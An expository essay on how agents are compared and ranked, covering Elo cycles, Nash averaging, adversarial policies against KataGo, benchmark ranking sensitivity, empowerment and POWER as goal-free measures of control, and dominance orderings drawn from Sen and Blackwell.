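Chess and Go players usually have Elo ratings, which predict the result of a game from the difference between the two players' ratings. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. These ratings assume that odds multiply, so if X has odds of 3 to 1 against Y, and Y has odds of 2 to 1 against Z, X must have odds of 6 to 1 against Z. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that Elo ratings can match all the winning probabilities exactly only if odds multiply this way for every group of three players. Rock, paper and scissors, for example, all get the same rating, so Elo predicts a 50 percent chance of rock beating scissors, although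 rock always wins.

"Re-evaluating Evaluation" splits the results of any set of contests into a transitive part, which ratings can describe, and a cyclic part, which ratings miss. Its example uses three Go players. Two are versions of AlphaGo, one using a "value network" to judge positions and the other a "policy network" to suggest moves, and the third is another program, Zen.

| Result | Actual frequency | Elo prediction | Extended prediction |
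|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The extended system picks the right favourite in all three, but it gives each player two more numbers to describe the cyclic part, so a player's strength is no longer a single number.

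Ratings and averages also depend on which agents are included. If a second copy of scissors is added, rock's average result improves because it now has two opponents it can beat. Balduzzi and colleagues propose "Nash averaging" to prevent this. They imagine two people who each choose a mixture of agents to compete for them, and find a mixture that no other mixture can beat on average. If several qualify, they use the most even one. Each agent's score is its average result against this mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, each option gets a third of the weight and all three tie. If a second copy of scissors is added, the two copies share scissors' third, and all the options still tie.

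Balduzzi and colleagues also applied a version of the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari video games, letting one side choose a mixture of games. Human players tied for first with the best programs. The researchers concluded that programs of the time seemed better than humans on average because the collection contained too many games that suited the programs.

Nash averaging still depends on which agents and tasks are included, and a small change in the data can greatly change the weights. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the scores may depend on just a few tasks even when the data covers many more. It also notes that a method that ignores copies of tasks cannot give important tasks extra weight.

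### A weak player that beats KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports a cycle involving KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and much stronger than the best humans. Some researchers had argued that real games such as Go become more transitive as players get better, so cycles should be rare among the strongest players.

Another program, the adversary, trained by playing against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves and could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies.

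The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). It tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. When Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They then trained a second adversary against the protected version. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The second adversary also beat the unprotected version.

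| KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any human with 4,096 steps. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Yet the adversary is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. In more than 2,300 games on a public server, it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is a novice's level. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats novices, and a novice beats the adversary. (The adversary chose its moves as if its human opponents were KataGo, which may have made it weaker, but Wang and colleagues doubt that this made much difference.)

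KataGo clearly does better than the novice against most opponents. But if we treat each opponent as an environment, KataGo doesn't dominate even the novice, because the novice does better against the adversary. Cycles may still become less common as skill increases among players who are all good at Go in general, but a tournament among such players might never have revealed KataGo's weakness against the adversary.

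Winning also depends on what a player knows about the opponent. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. The expert won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked program based on KataGo, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Learning the trick reversed the expected result without making the expert much better at Go in general.

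KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 percent of its games against a protected version of KataGo that used 4,096 search steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. None of them withstood newly trained adversaries.

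- *Training on ring positions.* A new adversary won 56 percent of its games against the version of KataGo from May 2024, which used 65,536 search steps.
- *Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence.* A new adversary won 81 percent of its games against the final version at 512 search steps. Training it took less than 5 percent of the computing power used for that version.
- *A different kind of neural network.* A program built on a vision transformer also lost to ring attacks.

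Over the nine rounds, each defended version could usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and each adversary could usually beat all the earlier versions. Both sides kept improving, but a new attacker could still easily beat the final version.

### How often benchmarks disagree with themselves

Problems with combining rankings get worse as the rankings differ more from task to task. Zhang and Hardt measured this for 18 benchmarks by comparing each benchmark's "diversity" (how much the order of the models varies across its tasks) with its "sensitivity" (how far irrelevant changes could shift the final ranking).

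For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, the irrelevant change was adding lower-ranked models, and the test was whether the order of the top fifth changed. In more than half of these benchmarks, this could move some model by at least half the length of the ranking. For seven benchmarks that average scores, the change was replacing some of the correct answers with random ones, which keeps the expected order within each task. More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive to these changes, and the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.61 for win rates and 0.96 for averages.

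The second correlation is less surprising than it looks, because random answers shrink the gaps between models on a task, which has the same effect on the ranking as giving that task less weight. Such a change is irrelevant only if the original weights were arbitrary.

Cycles are easy to find in benchmarks but not necessarily common. Gordienko and colleagues searched combinations of metrics and found cycles in 51 of HELM's 57 subjects. But when they tried nearly 200,000 combinations of subjects, models and metrics, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94 percent of them, compared with 67 percent for random rankings. Combining three measures of accuracy always gave a consistent ranking, while combining one measure of accuracy with speed and brevity did so 81 percent of the time.

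One explanation comes from a theorem by the economist Duncan Black, which rules out majority cycles when the number of voters is odd and their preferences are "single-peaked". Preferences are single-peaked if we can arrange the options along a line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. With three options, the condition is that at least one of them is never ranked last. In the cycle of X, Y and Z, each agent comes last once. On HELM's questions about human aging, three metrics each ranked a different model first, but one version of GPT-4 never came last, and the majority ranking was consistent.

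Other benchmarks are less orderly. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning tests, majority voting gave a consistent ranking for only 40 of 80 datasets. On another 21, one model beat every other, although there were cycles among the rest. For the remaining 19, Gordienko and colleagues suggest a shortlist, the smallest group of models in which every member beats every model outside it. This narrowed the choice in 18 cases. But the shortlist for X, Y and Z would include all three.

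Some cycles come from the judge. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose the better of two answers to an instruction. In comparisons among three models, GPT-4-Turbo's choices were inconsistent on 4 to 8 percent of instructions, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21 to 23 percent. One cause was that the judges favoured answers in a particular position. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that trying six different prompts brought only limited improvement in consistency.

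These cycles largely cancelled out when Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions, and with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge they found none among 20 models. But when they ranked the models by win rate against one fixed opponent, the order still depended on which opponent they chose. They got more reliable rankings by comparing every pair of models and fitting ratings to all the results.

*Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024), which is about algorithms that search for the best value of a function, notes that benchmark designers usually aim for a single total ranking despite Arrow's theorem. If they left some pairs unranked, dominance would meet all of Arrow's other conditions.

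## Measures of control that need no goal

Every comparison so far needs someone to say what counts as doing well. We could instead measure how much an agent can affect what happens to it, without specifying a goal. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, argue that we value being prepared without working out what for. For example, most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

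Empowerment, the best-known measure of control that needs no goal, is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed it as something a robot or animal could pursue when it has no particular task.

### From a lamp to a grid

Suppose someone sets a switch by tossing a coin and then looks at a lamp. If the lamp always follows the switch, seeing the lamp reveals the switch's position, which is 1 bit of information. If the switch is disconnected, seeing the lamp gives no information about it. If the lamp follows the switch 90 percent of the time, seeing it gives 0.53 bits on average. These amounts are the mutual information between the switch and the lamp, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about one from observing the other.

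Mutual information depends on the person's habits. If she always leaves the switch on, the lamp tells us nothing new about it, although she could turn it off whenever she liked. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the highest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input. Engineers use it to calculate how much a noisy telephone line can carry. For empowerment, the agent's actions are the message sent, and what it observes later is the message received:

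*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*).

Here *A* is a sequence of *n* actions, *S* is the agent's observation after the last one, and *I* is their mutual information. The maximum is over all probability distributions on action sequences.

Klyubin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on an endless grid. At each step it can stay where it is or move to one of the four neighbouring cells, and its sensor reports its position. After one step it can be in any of five cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. After two steps 13 cells are possible, which gives 3.70 bits. When each action sequence has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart.

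In a corner, two of the four moves run into a wall and leave the agent where it was. Its five actions then have only three different results, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Choosing among the five actions uniformly at random would give only 1.37 bits, because the agent would stay put three times out of five. To reach the maximum, it has to make each of the two unblocked moves a third of the time, so that all three cells are equally likely.

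### Horizon, sensors and resolution

The ranking of two positions can depend on the time horizon. With one step, an agent at the centre of a closed, plus-shaped chamber of five cells has 2.32 bits, and an agent in the corner of a large field has 1.58. With two steps, the agent in the corner can reach six cells and has 2.58 bits, while the one in the chamber can still reach only five and stays at 2.32.

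A very long horizon is also a problem, because it can give every position the same score. In a maze of 100 connected cells, an agent with enough time can reach every cell from anywhere, so each position scores 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can reach everything finds no position better than another.

Empowerment also counts only effects that the agent perceives. Klyubin and colleagues put a pushable box on the grid. The agent can do exactly the same things whether or not it can sense the box. If it can't, its five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as with no box. If it can, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because it can distinguish ways of reaching the same cell that leave the box in different places.

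*Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, defends this choice with another example. A neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the result, you will never know that you have this control. Ignoring such control makes sense for a quantity meant to guide the agent's own behaviour, but it makes less sense for an outsider who wants to know how much the agent can change. For example, the measure would not count a factory owner's power to poison a river if the owner could never find out about the poisoning.

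The score also depends on how finely the agent distinguishes its observations. Turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right have different results only if the feeling in the hands counts as well as the page. In the extreme case, where the agent remembers every action it has taken, all 3,125 sequences of five actions lead to different observations, and it scores 11.6 bits even if walls surround it on all four sides. With continuous quantities such as position, someone also has to choose a resolution. Measuring a robot's position along a track to the nearest centimetre instead of the nearest metre can add more than 6 bits.

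### Reacting midway

In the original definition, the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance, so the measure can miss control that depends on reacting. Suppose a lamp's switch is equally likely to work normally or in reverse, and the agent can see which before pressing it. A press chosen in advance doesn't change the odds that the lamp ends up on, so the original empowerment is zero. An agent that looks first can choose whether the lamp ends up on or off, which is 1 bit of control.

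Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, show the difference on a simulated bridge. The bridge is narrow, wind sometimes pushes the agent sideways, and falling into the water is fatal. The far side has much more open space. If empowerment is calculated over fixed sequences of actions, it drops as the agent starts to cross, because many of those sequences end in the water. An agent that always moves towards higher empowerment therefore stays where it is. If the calculation allows for corrections along the way, empowerment rises steadily across the bridge. The two versions give equal values without wind, and the gap between them grows as the wind gets stronger.

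However, their formula measures how much the actions *and the intermediate observations* together reveal about the final observation. Suppose a coin lands at random and then stays put, and the agent can only watch. Seeing the coin land reveals its final position, so the formula assigns the agent 1 bit. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes such noise, and they keep this version because it suits their algorithm.

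Directed information avoids the problem. At each step, it counts only the information that the actions provide about the next observation beyond what earlier observations already provide. The agent watching the coin then scores zero, and the agent that looks before pressing the switch still scores 1 bit.

### The fool and the genius

Empowerment is a maximum over everything an agent could do, so it doesn't depend on what the agent actually does. Two agents with the same body, in the same place, have the same empowerment even if one is far more intelligent. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) explicitly treats empowerment as a property of the link between a body and its surroundings, not as a score for any particular controller. In the terms used earlier, it measures position and not competence. An incompetent person with the password to a fortune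 would be highly empowered, provided that he could perceive the effects of using the money.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) takes the maximum over a stated set of agents instead of all possible ones, which lets the score reflect competence. If the set contains only agents with little memory or computing power, the maximum can be lower, so two robots with the same body but different processors could have different scores. Someone still has to decide which limits belong to the agent, and the score is for the best agent within them.

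Abel and colleagues also allow a set with a single member, which seems to measure what one particular agent does, but this version doesn't measure competence either. It gives higher scores for variety in the agent's actions, which a competent player may not need. A chess program that always plays the move it rates highest is fully predictable from its observations, so its moves add no information and it scores zero, while a program that picks its moves by tossing coins can score higher.

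### Control per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi account for energy by dividing the information that actions carry by the average energy those actions use. They choose the distribution over actions that maximizes this ratio, which is measured in bits per joule. They pair it with a separate measure of how much an agent learns about its environment per joule.

This ratio depends on which energy counts. Suppose a small robot can bring about four distinguishable results and uses 2 joules for any action sequence, while a large one can bring about eight and uses 4 joules. The small robot gets 1 bit per joule and the large one 0.75. If each also uses 4 joules to stay switched on for that time, the scores become 0.33 and 0.38, and the large robot scores higher.

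Takahashi and Hayashi recommend counting all the energy used within a stated boundary by default, including energy for the sensing and computing that control requires. They also suggest reporting empowerment at several energy budgets, because a ratio can be unreliable when some actions use almost no energy. They don't present the results as universal scores. A comparison requires the same boundary, horizon and resolution for both systems, so the ratio is useful for choosing between two robot arm designs but doesn't rank agents in general.

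### Averaging over goals

Turner and colleagues call their goal-averaged measure of position POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. For a state *s*,

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

The formula averages over reward functions *R*, each of which assigns a reward to every state. *V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from *s* onwards, with each step's reward counting *γ* times as much as the one before, where *γ* is between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent gets the current state's reward whatever it does. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step.

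Suppose an agent is at a port with ferries to three islands. Reaching an island takes one step, and the agent then stays there forever. If the island's reward is *r*, the expression inside the average is *γr* + *γ*²*r* + …, or *γr*/(1 − *γ*), and multiplying by the factor gives *r*. The best policy is to pick the island with the highest reward. If each island's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the highest of the three rewards is 3/4 on average, so the port has a POWER of 3/4. A second port, with a ferry only to a fourth island, has a POWER of 1/2.

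The philosopher David Thorstad objects that this result depends on the chosen distribution of reward functions. If every goal in the distribution gave the fourth island a reward of 0.9, the second port would be ahead by 0.9 to 0.75, with no change to the ferries.

Whether it is neutral to treat all the islands alike depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If the fourth island has ten villages and the agent can settle in any of them, we could give each village its own random reward. The second port's POWER would then be 10/11, or 0.91. The modeller has to decide whether the island counts as one outcome or ten, just as someone using empowerment has to choose a resolution.

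Averaging over goals also requires a common unit of reward. Suppose there are only two goals, equally likely. The first gives a reward of 1 only for the first island, and the second gives a reward of 1 only for the fourth. Both ports have a POWER of 1/2. Doubling the second goal's rewards doesn't change what an agent with that goal would prefer, but it raises the second port's POWER to 1 and leaves the first port's at 1/2. Thorstad's objection therefore seems right to me as a point about the numbers. We can calculate POWER without knowing an agent's goal, but we have to choose and defend a set of weights for the possible goals.

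### Influence without attainment

A person can have a lot of control and still be unable to get anything she wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how empowerment is related to the ability to reach goals. In its model, a robot assists a person without knowing which of several possible goals she has.

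One measure starts from the probabilities of a person reaching each goal if she pursued it. These probabilities reflect how she would actually behave, so poor choices lower them. Unlike empowerment, the measure therefore combines her competence with her position.

The link between the two is "goal revelation", the mutual information between the person's goal and the course of events. Suppose she has four equally likely goals, no two of which can come true together, and always reaches the one she pursues. Anyone who watches what happens can then work out which goal she had, which is 2 bits of information. That information can get into the world only through her actions, so her empowerment must be at least 2 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues extend this to imperfect success and prove a chain of inequalities:

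a minimum set by her ability to reach goals ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment.

(They use a version of empowerment that lets her react midway and counts the whole course of events.)

So if her empowerment is below 2 bits, she can't reliably reach all four goals. But high empowerment doesn't guarantee that she can. In one of their examples, a person has three steps, and the robot can give her either of two sets of controls. The first set is seven switches that have nothing to do with her goals, and all four goals stay blocked. At each step she can flip one switch or do nothing, so she has eight options per step and 9 bits of empowerment over three steps. With the second set she can reach any of the goals, but her empowerment is only 3.70 bits, because there are just 13 possible courses of events. She can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or reach none. A robot that maximized her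 empowerment would therefore give her the switches, which don't help her reach any goal.

Goal revelation can also be high without success. Suppose there are two goals and a device that, 90 percent of the time, delivers whichever one the person pursues, and otherwise fails in the same way for both. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires so that pursuing either goal delivers the other, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer can infer the goal just as well, but the person now never gets what she wants.

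These examples are contrived, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. They avoided both problems by making every outcome a possible goal and having the person choose the action most likely to reach her goal. Even so, empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in only 58 percent of environments, and goal revelation and the minimum agreed in 42 percent. The researchers compare this to a coin flip, which understates the agreement, because two random picks from 50 states would match 2 percent of the time. On average, the state with the highest minimum was also at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. The measures are reasonable substitutes when every outcome matters to someone's goals, but they can fail completely when most outcomes are irrelevant to them.

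The problem with the switches also affects comparisons between agents. A head of state who can only choose between war and peace gets at most 1 bit from that choice, however far the consequences spread, while someone who types one letter on a keyboard with 32 keys gets 5 bits. Armstrong's complaint that bits of optimization don't measure how much is at stake applies here too.

### Several agents at once

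When agents share an environment, each one's control depends on what the others do. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, calculate each agent's empowerment by treating the others' actions as noise. Each agent's best way of sending information through its actions affects how much noise the others face, so the calculation updates the agents in turn until none can improve its own empowerment. To keep the calculation manageable, the paper assumes that each action's effect is small and proportional to the action's size.

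The test used two simulated pendulums joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent could turn only its own pendulum and sense only its own angle. When both tried to maximize their own empowerment and one was much stronger, the strong one tended to swing upright and stay there, holding the weak one back through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both could stand upright, though each usually had less empowerment than a dominant agent would. If one agent instead maximized the other's empowerment, the agent it helped could get upright with less strength of its own.

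The second test used a flock of 125 agents that normally turn to match their neighbours. Under this rule, they all end up heading the same way, and their average empowerment falls because each has little control over its own direction. When each agent tried to maximize its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

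An agent in a group therefore has no single empowerment score until someone specifies how the others behave. The weaker pendulum's score depends on whether its neighbour dominates it or helps it, although its motor is the same in both cases. Increasing one agent's empowerment can also reduce another's. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which an assistant that maximized one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56 percent of the generated environments.

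### Which positions the measures can rank

Some comparisons don't depend on most of these choices. If one port has every ferry that another has, plus others, an agent there can do everything it could do at the other port. So its empowerment can't be lower with the same horizon and sensors, and its POWER can't be lower under any distribution of reward functions. This is essentially Tarsney's comparison of situations by the lotteries they offer.

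Outside such cases, empowerment and POWER can disagree. Suppose one port has reliable ferries to two islands. Another has ferries to three, but each reaches its own island only 85 percent of the time and otherwise drifts to one of the other two, with equal chances. With independent rewards between 0 and 1, as before, the scores are:

| Port | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Two reliable ferries | 1 bit | 0.67 |
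| Three unreliable ferries | 0.83 bits | 0.69 |

Empowerment is higher at the first port because the agent has precise control over where it ends up. POWER is higher at the second because a third island makes it more likely that at least one island is very good, which slightly outweighs the risk of drifting. Each measure gives a total ranking of positions once we fix its inputs, but which port ranks higher depends on whether we care more about precise control or expected reward. Neither measure can rank two agents at the same port with the same ferries, even if one agent always boards the wrong ferry.

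## Dominance: ranking only where every goal agrees

Empowerment and POWER never rank two ports in opposite orders when one has all of the other's ferries and some more. We could keep only comparisons of that kind and leave every other pair unranked. We would give up a single number, but we would no longer need weights, a common unit of success or a guess about anyone's goals. This approach works for both competence and position.

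### Why no policy dominates another everywhere

Economists call an option "Pareto optimal" if nothing dominates it, meaning that no alternative does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. In 2002 Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, whichever reference machine we choose. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in this class, including "do nothing", so we can't use Pareto optimality to distinguish good agents from bad ones.

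The Two Coins Game illustrates how the proof works. A stubborn player always guesses "one". An adaptable player guesses "one" until both coins have landed heads ten times in a row, then switches to "two". The adaptable player earns far more if the coins nearly always land heads, but she doesn't dominate the stubborn player if he does better in even one environment.

A rigged game could show two heads in each of the first ten rounds and then check the eleventh guess. If the guess is "one", the game gives the maximum reward in every later round. Any other guess ends all rewards. The players behave identically for ten rounds, so both reach the test, but only the stubborn player guesses "one".

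We can do the same for any two policies that earn different rewards somewhere. We find a history after which they act differently, and build an environment that replays this history and then rewards one of the two actions forever. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", because they reward one policy and punish its rivals. A buddy environment only has to store one finite history and one action, so it is computable even if the policy it rewards is not. It also needs only finitely many internal states, so limiting the class to finite machines wouldn't exclude it.

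Nobody would use the rigged game to test intelligence. A weighted average could give it a tiny weight, but dominance has no weights, so a single absurd environment can block any comparison.

This also makes dominance hard to establish from ordinary test results. Suppose one agent is better than another at each of 50 tasks, and each test has a 95 percent chance of showing it. If the tests are independent, the better agent scores higher on all 50 only 8 percent of the time.

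### Restricting the class

Dominance is therefore informative only if we restrict the class of environments. For agents A, B and C in the earlier table, dominance ranks fewer pairs as the class grows.

| Environments in the class | Pairs that dominance ranks |
|---|---|
| Strategy, persuasion | A over B, A over C, B over C |
| Strategy, persuasion, dexterity | A over C, B over C |
| Those three and a buddy environment for C | None |

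(There is one exception. If two agents tie in every environment of a class, adding an environment can break the tie.)

One way to restrict the class is to exclude traps. Every buddy environment punishes a single action forever, so we might consider only environments in which an agent can always recover. Leike and Hutter mention a positive result for a class of this kind, in which the agent sees the full state of its environment, can always get from any state to any other, and looks further and further ahead as time passes. An agent that starts with a prior over these environments and updates it by Bayes's rule eventually performs as well as possible in each of them, so no other policy has better long-run performance anywhere in the class. The class is broad, but it excludes death, bankruptcy and every other irreversible mistake.

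The other way is to list what we care about. In *The Standard of Living*, the economist Amartya Sen (1985) does this for people's lives. If one way of life has more of some valued thing than another, and no less of any, it has the higher standard of living. Sen calls this the "dominance partial ordering" and notes that welfare economists use the same reasoning when they say that a change is good if it benefits someone and harms nobody. Critics of that principle, including Sen, object to the list rather than the reasoning, because the list contains only people's utilities. Likewise, most disagreement about dominance between agents is likely to be about which environments belong in the class.

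### Comparisons on which many weightings agree

A list still leaves many pairs unranked, and Sen thinks it very unlikely that dominance alone would let us make all the comparisons we want. To rank more pairs, we need at least a rough view of how much each thing matters.

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had concentrated on two extreme cases, in which different people's welfare is either fully comparable or not comparable at all. Sen (1999) uses the Emperor Nero to illustrate a case between these extremes. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even if we can't measure everyone's gains and losses in one exact unit.

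We can treat agents the same way, by accepting a range of weightings and keeping only the comparisons that hold under all of them. Suppose committee members give dexterity anywhere from 10 to 25 percent of the weight. B overtakes A only above 30 percent, so they all rank A above B and don't need to agree on an exact weight. If their weights range from 10 to 40 percent, A and B stay unranked.

Dominance is the extreme case in which we accept every possible weighting. Accepting fewer weightings lets us compare more pairs, and accepting only one gives a total ranking. Sen reports that quite limited comparability is often enough to reach a definite decision.

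The drawback is that using weights brings back the common scale. If the test requires two successes in a row, A stays ahead until dexterity's weight reaches 33 percent, instead of 30 percent.

### Which futures a position allows

To rank positions, we first have to decide what to compare. Sen describes two poor people, one of whom has a higher income and eats more but is worse nourished because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. He concludes that the standard of living depends on what people can do and be, which he calls their capabilities, and not on what they own.

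*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) similarly defines one position as at least as powerful as another if an agent there can bring about every future that it could bring about from the other. A future here is a record of how much time an agent spends in each state and what it does there, with later time counting for less. Oberman's example of an unranked pair is a person who is wealthy but housebound and one who is poor but mobile.

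This is the same as doing at least as well for every utility function. Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the share of discounted time that the agent spends taking action *a* in state *s*. The value of a policy is the sum of *f*(*s*, *a*) × *u*(*s*, *a*) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − *γ*, where *u* is the utility function and *γ* discounts later steps as in POWER.

If one position offers every future that another does, its best future is at least as good under any goal. For example, suppose one port has reliable ferries to islands 1 and 2, while another has a single ferry that is equally likely to drift to either island. An agent at the first port can get the same gamble by tossing a coin to choose a ferry, so it has no reason to prefer the drifting ferry under any goal.

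For the other direction, suppose the drifting ferry reaches island 3 one time in ten, a chance the reliable port can't match. An agent that cares only about island 3 would choose the drifting ferry. The same argument works in general. An agent can mix any two of its futures by tossing a coin, so the set of futures is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. For any future outside a convex set, some utility function ranks it above everything in the set. So if one position lacks a future that a second position offers, the second position is better for some goal.

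Taken literally, though, the definition leaves any two different states unranked, because the record of a future includes the present moment. Suppose a goal rewards only being at the port with the drifting ferry. An agent already there collects the reward at once, while an agent anywhere else has to travel first and can never collect as much. Every state has a goal that favors it in this way, just as every policy has a buddy environment.

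The order becomes useful again if we leave these goals out. We can count only what happens after the first step, as POWER does, or only the final outcome, if the agent must leave the ports immediately. Oberman's main results avoid the problem by comparing the same person in the same state under different amounts of outside influence.

### What every measure of power must respect

Oberman calls this partial order the first layer of the definition of power. The second layer consists of scalarizations, which give each set of futures a number that never falls when the set grows. Examples include POWER, empowerment, and the value of a position to one person. All scalarizations are consistent with the partial order, so two of them can rank a pair of sets in opposite orders only if the pair is unranked in the partial order.

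Neither of the two ports on which empowerment and POWER disagreed dominates the other. The port with two reliable ferries can guarantee reaching island 1, which the other can't. The port with three unreliable ferries can offer an 85 percent chance of reaching island 3, which the reliable port can't reach at all. A measure that respects the dominance order can still score two ports equally when one dominates the other. For example, a new ferry to an island that someone would never visit can raise a port's empowerment without making the port more valuable to her.

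Reasonable requirements narrow the choice of number but don't settle it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) starts with a score for how well a person can reach each of her possible goals and combines these scores into one. Among other conditions, the combined score must treat all goals alike, rise whenever any individual score rises, and ignore goals she has no chance of reaching. The paper shows that any rule meeting all the conditions must transform each score, add the results, and then transform the total.

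These conditions don't determine the transformation. Suppose a person has two possible goals. In one situation she could reach either with probability 0.5, and in another she could reach one with probability 0.8 but never the other. The first situation ranks higher if we add the probabilities (1.0 to 0.8), but the second ranks higher if we add their squares (0.64 to 0.50).

We don't have to choose a single ranking when we can prove something about the partial order itself. Oberman proves such a result for a person who gets advice from an AI system. With probability *ε* she follows the advice, and otherwise she follows her own plan. Her power is what she can guarantee for each utility function, even if the adviser sends the worst possible messages for that function.

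Oberman proves that a higher *ε* never improves what she can guarantee, whatever the utility function. An adviser with more influence can always imitate one with less by sometimes telling her to do what she was going to do anyway, so it can do at least as much damage. As *ε* rises, every measure of her power that respects the order must therefore fall or stay the same.

In Oberman's smallest example, the person can earn 1 per round by doing a hard but valuable task, but can guarantee herself only 1 − *ε*. If the adviser happens to always recommend the valuable task, she still earns 1 per round, but her guarantee is no higher. The proof assumes that the advisers can recommend anything she might do, and that her own plan doesn't use what the advice says. Oberman leaves open whether the guarantee of someone who learns from the advice also falls steadily as *ε* rises.

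### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

The idea of requiring every goal to agree comes from statistics. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied when one experiment is more informative than another, whatever the results are used for. He took the definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. In any decision problem, each way of using an experiment's results gives a list of expected losses, one for each possible state of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it can achieve every list of losses that the other can.

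Suppose a patient is either ill or healthy, and a doctor can choose among three tests.

| Test | Right when the patient is ill | Right when the patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 90% |
| Q | 80% | 80% |
| R | 100% | 60% |

Reversing one in eight of P's results at random makes it exactly as reliable as Q. The doctor can therefore achieve anything with P that she can achieve with Q, so P is at least as good for every purpose. But P and R are incomparable. If half the patients are ill, R is better when missing an illness is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, and P is better when the two mistakes are equally bad.

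Blackwell's theorem states that one experiment is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem exactly when adding noise to the first can produce the second (*Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, 2026). In 1951, Blackwell could prove both directions only for two possible states of the world. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof of the general equivalence and extended it to experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

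The theorem is useful because finding the right kind of noise is an ordinary calculation, while checking every possible goal seems hopeless. We don't need to check every prior belief about the patient either. *Comparing experiments in discounted problems* (2024) notes that comparing experiments state by state gives the same order as comparing average results under a prior that rules out no state. Doubling the probability of illness relative to health has the same effect on a decision as doubling the losses when the patient is ill, and the set of all decision problems already includes the one with doubled losses.

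Restricting the decision problems produces more comparisons, just as restricting the environments does for agents. Blackwell also considered problems with at most *k* possible actions. If one experiment is at least as good as another for problems with up to ten actions, it is also at least as good for those with up to nine. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) shows that requiring one experiment to be at least as good as another for every *k* gives the full order. With only two states, as in the medical example, two actions are enough to give the full order. With more states, the order based on two actions ranks some pairs that the full order doesn't, according to *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2025).

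That paper also argues that Blackwell's order is the wrong one for moral hazard problems, such as when an employer uses noisy results to reward effort. An order that covers all decision problems can still leave out the kind of problem we have.

### Predicting choices without knowing the goal

Information also adds to an agent's power, in the sense of giving it more lotteries to choose from. Tarsney points out that an agent with new information can always act as if it didn't have it. If the information is free, the agent keeps every lottery it had before and may gain others.

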